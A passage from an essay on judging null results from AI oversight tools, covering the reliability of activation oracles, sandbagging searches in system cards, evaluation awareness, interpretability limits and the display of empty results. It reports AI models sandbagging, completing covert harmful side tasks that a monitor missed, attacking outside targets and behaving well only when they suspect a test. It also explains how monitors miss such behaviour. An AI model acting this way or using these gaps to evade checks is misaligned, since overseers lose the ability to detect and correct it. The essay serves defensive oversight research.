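| A model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The specialised oracle did worst. A simple classifier could still recover the word from the oracle's own activations, but the oracle had become less able to turn that information into an answer. The probability it gave to the right word recovered the most when the researchers removed the changes that training had made to its middle layers. One plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to disregard the secret word because it was present in all of the activations and seldom relevant to the training questions.

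The blind spot was specific to the word. The researchers also trained target models with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon". The oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. An auditor who checked the "leaf" oracle by planting "moon" would conclude that it worked.

With the earlier 2% prior and 5% false-alarm rate, a null result from an oracle that finds 94% of secrets would leave a 0.13% chance that a secret is present. If the auditor assumed that rate but the oracle found only 35%, the real chance would be 1.4%, about ten times as high. The oracles also often named a wrong word with confidence instead of reporting nothing, and an auditor looking for one particular secret would have taken its absence from the answer as a null result.

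The study used only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and five words. The differences were smaller for target models that had learned to refuse questions about their secret, though the specialised oracles still had no reliable advantage.

### What system cards say when they find nothing

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, contain many null results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes a search for sandbagging. A grader model read samples of transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities and rated none above 1 out of 10. The table applies the rule of three to these samples and to OpenAI's finding that Astra never reached severity 4, the highest level on its monitor's scale.

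| Null result | Search | Upper bound if the search caught every case | Upper bound if it caught one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No severity-4 behaviour from GPT-6 Astra | 54,218 coding tasks | 0.006% | 0.06% |
| No sandbagging by Mythos 5.1 in cybersecurity tests | 300 transcripts | 1% | 10% |
| No sandbagging by a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards in chemical and biological tests | 500 transcripts | 0.6% | 6% |

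Neither company gives a detection rate beside these results, so a reader can't tell which column is closer to the truth. OpenAI's synthetic tests do show that its monitor can recognise at least some severity-4 behaviour. For sandbagging, the grader may be a bigger weakness than the sample size. A model that deliberately underperformed would probably do so in many transcripts, but the grader might not notice. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag when told to without alerting monitors built to catch it. According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI also wrote in its card that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

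Anthropic also states in its card that monitoring of internal use "did not surface any instance" of sandbagging, overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. A test described elsewhere in the card, called LinuxArena, helps to interpret this result. The model had an ordinary job to do on a computer and secret instructions to complete a harmful side task without raising suspicion. The monitor used the same prompt that Anthropic uses for its internal traffic. When Mythos 5.1 could write only one short sentence per turn, it completed the side task in about half of its attempts and did so undetected in about 22%, which suggests that the monitor missed over 40% of the completed side tasks. The researchers had searched for prompts that made the model stealthy, so this is closer to a worst case than to the monitor's usual performance. The null result for internal use is therefore better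 evidence against careless misconduct than against careful sabotage.

A search can also miss problems because it leaves out the transcripts that contain them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents that it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while preparing transcripts for the evaluation organisation METR, it found another set with internet access that the scan had not covered. That set contained a fourth incident, which the first scan would have missed even with a perfect detector. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

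Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots in its automated audit, including very long tasks, groups of agents, languages other than English and tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. It also acknowledges that outside evaluators caught recent incidents that its internal tests missed. An instance of Claude Mythos 5 reviewed a draft of the assessment and pointed out that the list didn't mention how thinly the audit covered some rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that no feasible number of tests could characterise behaviours that rare.

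The arithmetic supports Anthropic's reply. If a model misbehaved once in 100,000 sessions, an audit of 4,100 sessions, about the size of Anthropic's, would have a 4% chance of including an example, while ten million ordinary sessions would include about 100. A model could in theory evade audits by misbehaving at random, very rarely. Current models seem bad at this strategy. When Anthropic asked models to take a harmless action 1% of the time, Mythos 5.1 never took it in 4,000 samples per setting unless the prompt supplied a source of randomness or a procedure for making one. But a fault that appears only in unusual circumstances would be just as rare without any deliberate strategy.

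The same model can also get different results in tests of different situations. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. Sol's result is a positive control because it shows that the setup could elicit an attack. But when UK AISI tested Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 samples. It did so in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that seeing no failures in its tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

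### When the model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

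Suppose an auditor observes no misconduct in 1,000 independent tests, but the model recognised half of them as tests. If it always behaves well when it suspects a test, only the other 500 count, and the upper bound on its misconduct rate doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%. If it recognised all 1,000, the results give no upper bound on its misconduct rate outside tests.

OpenAI tried to account for awareness of evaluation in its simulation of coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol, close to the 53% reduction across all tasks. This is decent evidence that suspicion stated in the reasoning did not produce the improvement, but it does not rule out an effect from unstated suspicion.

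Some evidence suggests that such suspicion exists. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder on an early version of Mythos 5.1 during a long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user. The model handled the conversation well, and nobody in it mentioned graders, but the autoencoder's descriptions included "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". Such descriptions contain many made-up details, so one alone is weak evidence, although similar ones appeared at several points in the conversation.

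*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites evaluation awareness as a reason to doubt Astra's perfect score on the planted shortcut. Evaluation awareness is also a reason to doubt bad results. UK AISI found that Astra often considered whether its hacking environment was a simulation. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly believes to be fake, those 60 attacks are weaker evidence of what it would do to real targets. UK AISI is running further experiments on this.

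### Can interpretability rule out deception?

Some researchers hope that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can escape these problems, because a model's internal processing should be harder to fake than its behaviour. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) explains why he no longer expects it to yield highly reliable safeguards. Researchers can find evidence of deception inside a model, but to prove its absence they would have to know that they had not overlooked the relevant part. Nanda asks whether understanding 90%, 99% or even 99.99% of a model would be enough. Current tools leave some of a model's activity unexplained, and that activity could include deception.

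One commenter on the post suggests a way around this. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part, leaving out the rest and any deception in it. Another replies that existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they try to explain. A reconstruction may also carry over information that nobody has understood, so even a working copy of the model would not show that researchers understood everything in it.

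Nanda still wants interpretability as one layer of defence among several. The calculation at the start of this section supports that view, since a null result can be useful without being proof. Suppose behavioural tests catch 60% of faults and an interpretability tool catches 30%, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If their mistakes are independent, null results from both lower a 2% chance of a fault to 0.63%, compared with 0.85% for the behavioural tests alone. If the interpretability tool catches only faults that the behavioural tests also catch, its null result adds almost no evidence.

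The disagreement is therefore partly about what an overseer needs to establish. Nobody can use these tools to show the 99.9% reliability that Nanda suggests as a possible standard for preventing a catastrophe. A developer choosing between two models or deciding where to look next can use much weaker evidence, provided someone has measured how often the tool detects what it is meant to detect. This is hardest to measure for a model that can adapt to the tool, because researchers can plant only the kinds of deception they have thought of.

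## How should a screen show an empty result and its uncertainty?

A null result is useful only if the reader knows how the tool reached it, and a blank screen doesn't show that. The tool may have searched well and found nothing, or searched with little chance of finding anything. The search may also have crashed partway through, or never have been run.

### Four messages in place of a blank

An oversight tool could print a different message in each case. These examples use invented figures for a transcript of 38,000 tokens:

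| State | Example message |
|---|---|
| Checked, found nothing | "No unauthorised file deletion found. Searched: all 38,000 tokens. Detection rate: 92% of 200 planted cases. Strongest score: 0.31 (threshold 0.62)." |
| Checked with a weak tool | "No sandbagging found, but this check misses most cases. Searched: all 38,000 tokens. Detection rate: 15% of 60 planted cases. Strongest score: 0.44 (threshold 0.50)." |
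| Not checked | "Not checked for data leaks. Searched: nothing, because this check works only in English. Detection rate: none for this language. Strongest score: none (threshold 0.70)." |
| Failed to run | "Check for data leaks failed. Searched: 11,000 of 38,000 tokens before a memory error. Detection rate: unknown for a partial search. Strongest score so far: 0.22 (threshold 0.70). Run again." |

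With the earlier 2% base rate and 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of a fault after a null result would be 0.17% if the check detects 92% of faults and 1.8% if it detects 15%. A blank screen would look the same in both cases. No sharp line separates weak checks from good ones, so the tool should print the detection rate as well as a label.

A tool may have searched the same transcript well for deleted files, poorly for sandbagging and not at all for data leaks, so the screen needs a separate message for each kind of fault.

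Radiologists already report absence this way. If a doctor orders a chest X-ray for a patient with sudden breathlessness, the report may include "no pneumothorax", meaning no collapsed lung. This is a relevant negative, a finding that matters to the doctor's question and that the radiologist looked for but did not see. The report doesn't list every disease the patient lacks. It may also include a limit, for example that the patient's movement blurred the smallest vessels.

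An oversight tool could report a specific negative, such as "no messages to outside addresses", instead of "no problems". A radiologist who works from a template can leave a standard negative in the report without having looked, and software could make the same mistake. A tool should print a negative only after the corresponding check has finished.

### Fixed scales and fading colours

The message can appear with a simple picture, such as a bar from 0 to 1 marking the threshold and the strongest score. The reader can then see whether that score fell just below the threshold or far below it, without any coloured text. The bar has to keep the same scale in every case, and the threshold has to be higher for longer transcripts, since the strongest meaningless score rises with length.

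Showing uncertainty in the colours themselves is harder. One method gives each value a colour and weakens it as the value becomes less certain. Another, the value-suppressing palette, merges neighbouring colours as certainty falls. *Reframing Spatial Uncertainty Visualisation with a Layered Grammar of Graphics* (2026) explains that this palette has more distinct colours for reliable values than for uncertain ones, which directs attention to the reliable areas.

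In *Colour Blinded by the Noise*, Mason, Rogers and colleagues (2026) tested whether these methods hide patterns that are probably noise. They adapted the test for colour blindness in which a number appears among coloured dots. Each image had about 1,000 dots, about a fifth of which formed a digit. They varied how much the digit's average value differed from the background's and how uncertain each dot's value was. For each of 125 images, 137 people picked a digit or said there was none.

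| Display | How it shows uncertainty | Effect of greater uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary colours | Not at all | None |
| Fading colours | Less saturated colours | No measurable effect |
| Value-suppressing palette | Merged colours | Hid the digit at the highest uncertainty, even when the difference was real |
| Pixels | 50 plausible values for each dot, as small coloured squares | The digit gradually became harder to see |
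| Transparent layers | The same 50 values, blended into one colour | The digit gradually became harder to see |

Fading the colours hid doubtful patterns no better than a display that ignored uncertainty. People could still see the digit in pale colours. The two displays based on samples roughly matched the results of statistical tests, but they showed too little when uncertainty was low and too much when it was high.

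People reported a digit in about 3% of the null images, in which the digit and background did not differ. Some commented that they guessed because they thought they were always supposed to see a number. The instructions for an oversight tool should therefore say that an empty answer is acceptable, even if the display can show an empty result.

The value-suppressing palette also depends on a scale fixed in advance. *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation Research* (2024) shows this with two maps of the same data. The pattern is visible when the scale comes from prior knowledge, but disappears when the software sets the scale from the range of the data. The same rescaling fault makes harmless and alarming transcripts look identical, but here it hides a real pattern. A developer who uses such a palette would have to fix the scales for both suspicion and uncertainty, for example from known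 null cases.

### Samples and line-ups

Software can also show plausible values one after another in an animation called a hypothetical outcome plot, where each frame is one random draw. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) describes a version that loops through 20 frames at 2.5 frames per second. A study summarised in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) found that people compared two or three uncertain quantities more accurately with these animations than with error bars or violin plots, which draw the shape of a distribution.

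Suppose a passage has a suspicion score of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. If the error follows a bell curve, the passage would be highlighted in about 3 of 20 frames. An overseer who watches the whole loop learns that the evidence is weak, but one who glances at the screen during one of those frames sees only a highlight. Flashing text may also attract more attention than it deserves.

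Showing repeated samples helps only if they vary more when error is more likely. Mahmud's AI reviewers often gave the same wrong verdict all five times, so an animation of those verdicts would hardly change.

In the line-up test, software places the real plot at random among plots of noise, usually 19 of them, and the reader picks the one that looks most different. With 19 noise plots, a reader who is guessing has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real one. In *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015), 11 of 73 people picked the real plot from one line-up, when about 4 would have done so by guessing. The published p-value is 0.017. Independent guesses would give about 0.001, but the published value is higher because all 73 people saw the same 20 plots, and many of them might be drawn to the same noise plot.

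The test works well on statistical graphs. *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups* (2014) cites an experiment in which people performed about as well as conventional tests. In another part of that research, described in *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023), people did much better than the conventional test when the data violated its assumptions.

An overseer could check an attribution map with a line-up, in which the software shows the real map of a transcript among 19 maps of the same transcript from networks with random weights. If the overseer can't pick out the real map, its highlights are no evidence of anything the model learned. If three overseers each see a different set of random maps, the chance that at least two pick the real one by guessing is about 0.7%. Looking at 20 maps for every transcript would take too long, so the test is better suited to approving a tool or checking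 an important finding. It also works only with people who have not seen the real map before.

### Highlights in text from language models

Experiments on highlighting in AI-written code and text show that it matters a great deal what the highlights measure. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three short pieces of faulty AI-written code to fix, with ten minutes for each. One piece had no highlights. In another, the software highlighted tokens the model had given a low probability. In the third, it highlighted tokens that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed when fixing the same code. The researchers set the thresholds so that both methods highlighted about the same amount.

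| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed by the final code | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers changed | – | 26.1% | 64.7% |
| The same tokens changed when nothing was highlighted | – | 23.2% | 46.5% |

Highlights based on the model's probability gave no benefit. A low probability often means only that the model had many good options, as when it names a variable. One participant called these highlights "noise" and ignored them. Highlights based on likely edits saved time and directed people to the right places, although the difference in tests passed was not statistically significant.

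The better highlights came from the edits of people who had already fixed the same code, and a real tool would not have those edits. A developer would have to train a model to predict them from records of other programmers' work. Every piece of code in the study also contained errors, so the study doesn't show how either kind of highlight would affect a programmer checking correct code.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions using web search and an AI that was right on four of them. People who saw each of the AI's words shaded red according to the model's uncertainty agreed with the AI more often than people who saw no uncertainty (73.0% compared with 67.4%), but were no more accurate. Some may have taken pale words as confirmed, even though models are often confident when they are wrong.

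Another group saw a diagram with an uncertainty score for each step of the argument. They clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty scores, and searched the web less. Their accuracy didn't change either. The displays differed in design and in how the software calculated uncertainty, so the study can't separate the effect of detail from these differences.

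*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring uncertainty in parts of a text, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unhighlighted parts. Methods that measure how consistently a model answers will score a falsehood as certain if the model repeats it. A display could reduce the confusion by using white only for text that a tool has checked for a named fault, and a grey pattern for unchecked text.

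In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against a document. Explanations from a language model made them faster, but also more reliant on the answers and worse at detecting wrong ones. Passages retrieved from the document were a better compromise, though the whole document may be best for complicated questions. An overseer checking a null result may similarly do better with the highest-scoring passage than with an AI's explanation of why that passage is harmless.

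### Status marks for people who oversee agents

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a display that resembles the four-state proposal. It marked each requirement of a web-browsing agent's task with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if something contradicted it. Twelve people judged whether the agent's answers were correct, half using this display and half using an ordinary log.

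Participants found errors faster with the marks, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But the published averages imply that they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display. When they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the marks and 3.6 without them. The marks were based on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly counted as met got a green tick. One participant complained that a tick looked like 100% confidence.

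The study is small, but it identifies a danger in labelling states clearly. A tick that means "the agent thinks so" looks the same as one that means "an independent check with a 92% detection rate found no fault". Showing the source and detection rate might help, but the study did not test that.

People also have trouble correcting AI judges. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, including 55% of the largest and 29% of the smallest. They also wrongly disputed 10% of the correct ratings.

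### Does an empty screen make people complacent?

The main objection to empty results is that people who see them may stop looking, so a problem the tool missed can go unnoticed for longer. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this. In the study, 36 people built six small Python functions with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks despite a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

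People fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A passed check is a null result from a weak tool, and one general warning at the start did not make people treat the tool as weak.

People may become less vigilant after even a short period without visible failures. When a task with a hidden defect came straight after a visible failure, people caught the defect in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct task came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. But the second figure comes from only six people, and overall, people caught about 40% of hidden defects whether or not they had recently seen a failure. The study therefore does not establish how quickly vigilance fades.

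People miss more targets when targets are rare, as described earlier, and this is further evidence. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in those cases and decide sooner that nothing is there.

Always highlighting something is not a good remedy. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes an experiment in which people had to pick the item that most resembled the target in every image, whether or not the target was there. They no longer missed more targets when targets were rare, but they also picked something in every empty image. When other researchers followed up by also asking people to decide whether the item they picked was the target, the extra misses returned at that second step. A tool that always highlights something likewise leaves the overseer to decide whether the highlighted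 item matters.

Reading everything can also be dull. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with students. The tutors called the work tiring and boring, and were unsure whether their comments changed anything. A filter that let them choose conversations made the work more interesting, but they still found it repetitive.

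The harm from complacency depends on the tool's detection rate. If 10 of 10,000 transcripts are harmful, a tool with a 90% detection rate returns an empty result for one of them, while a tool with a 10% rate does so for nine. Suppose overseers would recognise half of these if they read every unflagged transcript. By skipping them, overseers would miss an additional 0.5 harmful transcripts on average with the good tool and 4.5 with the weak one. The complacency objection is therefore much stronger against a weak tool, which is a reason to make its empty results look different from a good tool's.

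### Spot checks and planted cases

Overseers could answer the objection by reading a random sample of the transcripts in which the tool found nothing. This will rarely find a harmful transcript that a good tool missed. If about one in 9,500 unflagged transcripts is harmful, a sample of 100 has roughly a 1% chance of including it. But spot checks are good at revealing that a tool has broken. If 5% of unflagged transcripts were harmful and readers recognised half of those they saw, 100 checks would have a 92% chance of finding at least one.

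Spot checks are themselves a search for something rare, so readers may miss problems. Planting known problems among the samples could help, and would also measure how many readers catch. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students looked for a letter that appeared in 10% of 250 images. When the researchers added 50 images, many or all of which contained the letter, and gave feedback on them, students found the letter more often in the original images. They also searched about 8% longer before deciding that it was absent, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

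The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones, so an overseer who practises on planted file deletions may become no better at noticing sandbagging. The planting rate was also high, at one added image for every five real ones. A team that spot-checks 100 transcripts a week would need to add about 20 planted ones to match it.

Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites seven attempted remedies. Only bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback helped, and these also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve cancer detection compared with having two people read each image. Telling people where they have already looked doesn't seem to help either, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*.

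Feedback can make people more reluctant to report rare targets if it mostly confirms that nothing was there. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which this reluctance grew only when people received feedback on their answers. Feedback given only during bursts of frequent targets had the opposite effect, because it led people to expect more targets. An oversight tool might therefore work better if it gave feedback on planted cases instead of displaying a growing count of clean transcripts. In the coding study, people saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice could also explain the increase.

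Researchers have tested token highlights, status marks and explanations on people checking AI output, but the evidence above for uncertainty palettes, line-ups and animated samples comes from maps and graphs. Most of the evidence that planted cases counter complacency comes from visual search. Even research on human oversight of AI consists largely of artificial checking tasks or conceptual arguments, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026).

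None of these display experiments used an AI overseer. An AI overseer would usually receive the four messages as text, so colours and animation may not matter, but it could still treat a missing result as a clean one. Developers could easily test this by giving it the same transcripts with each of the four messages and measuring how often it searches further and what it finds.
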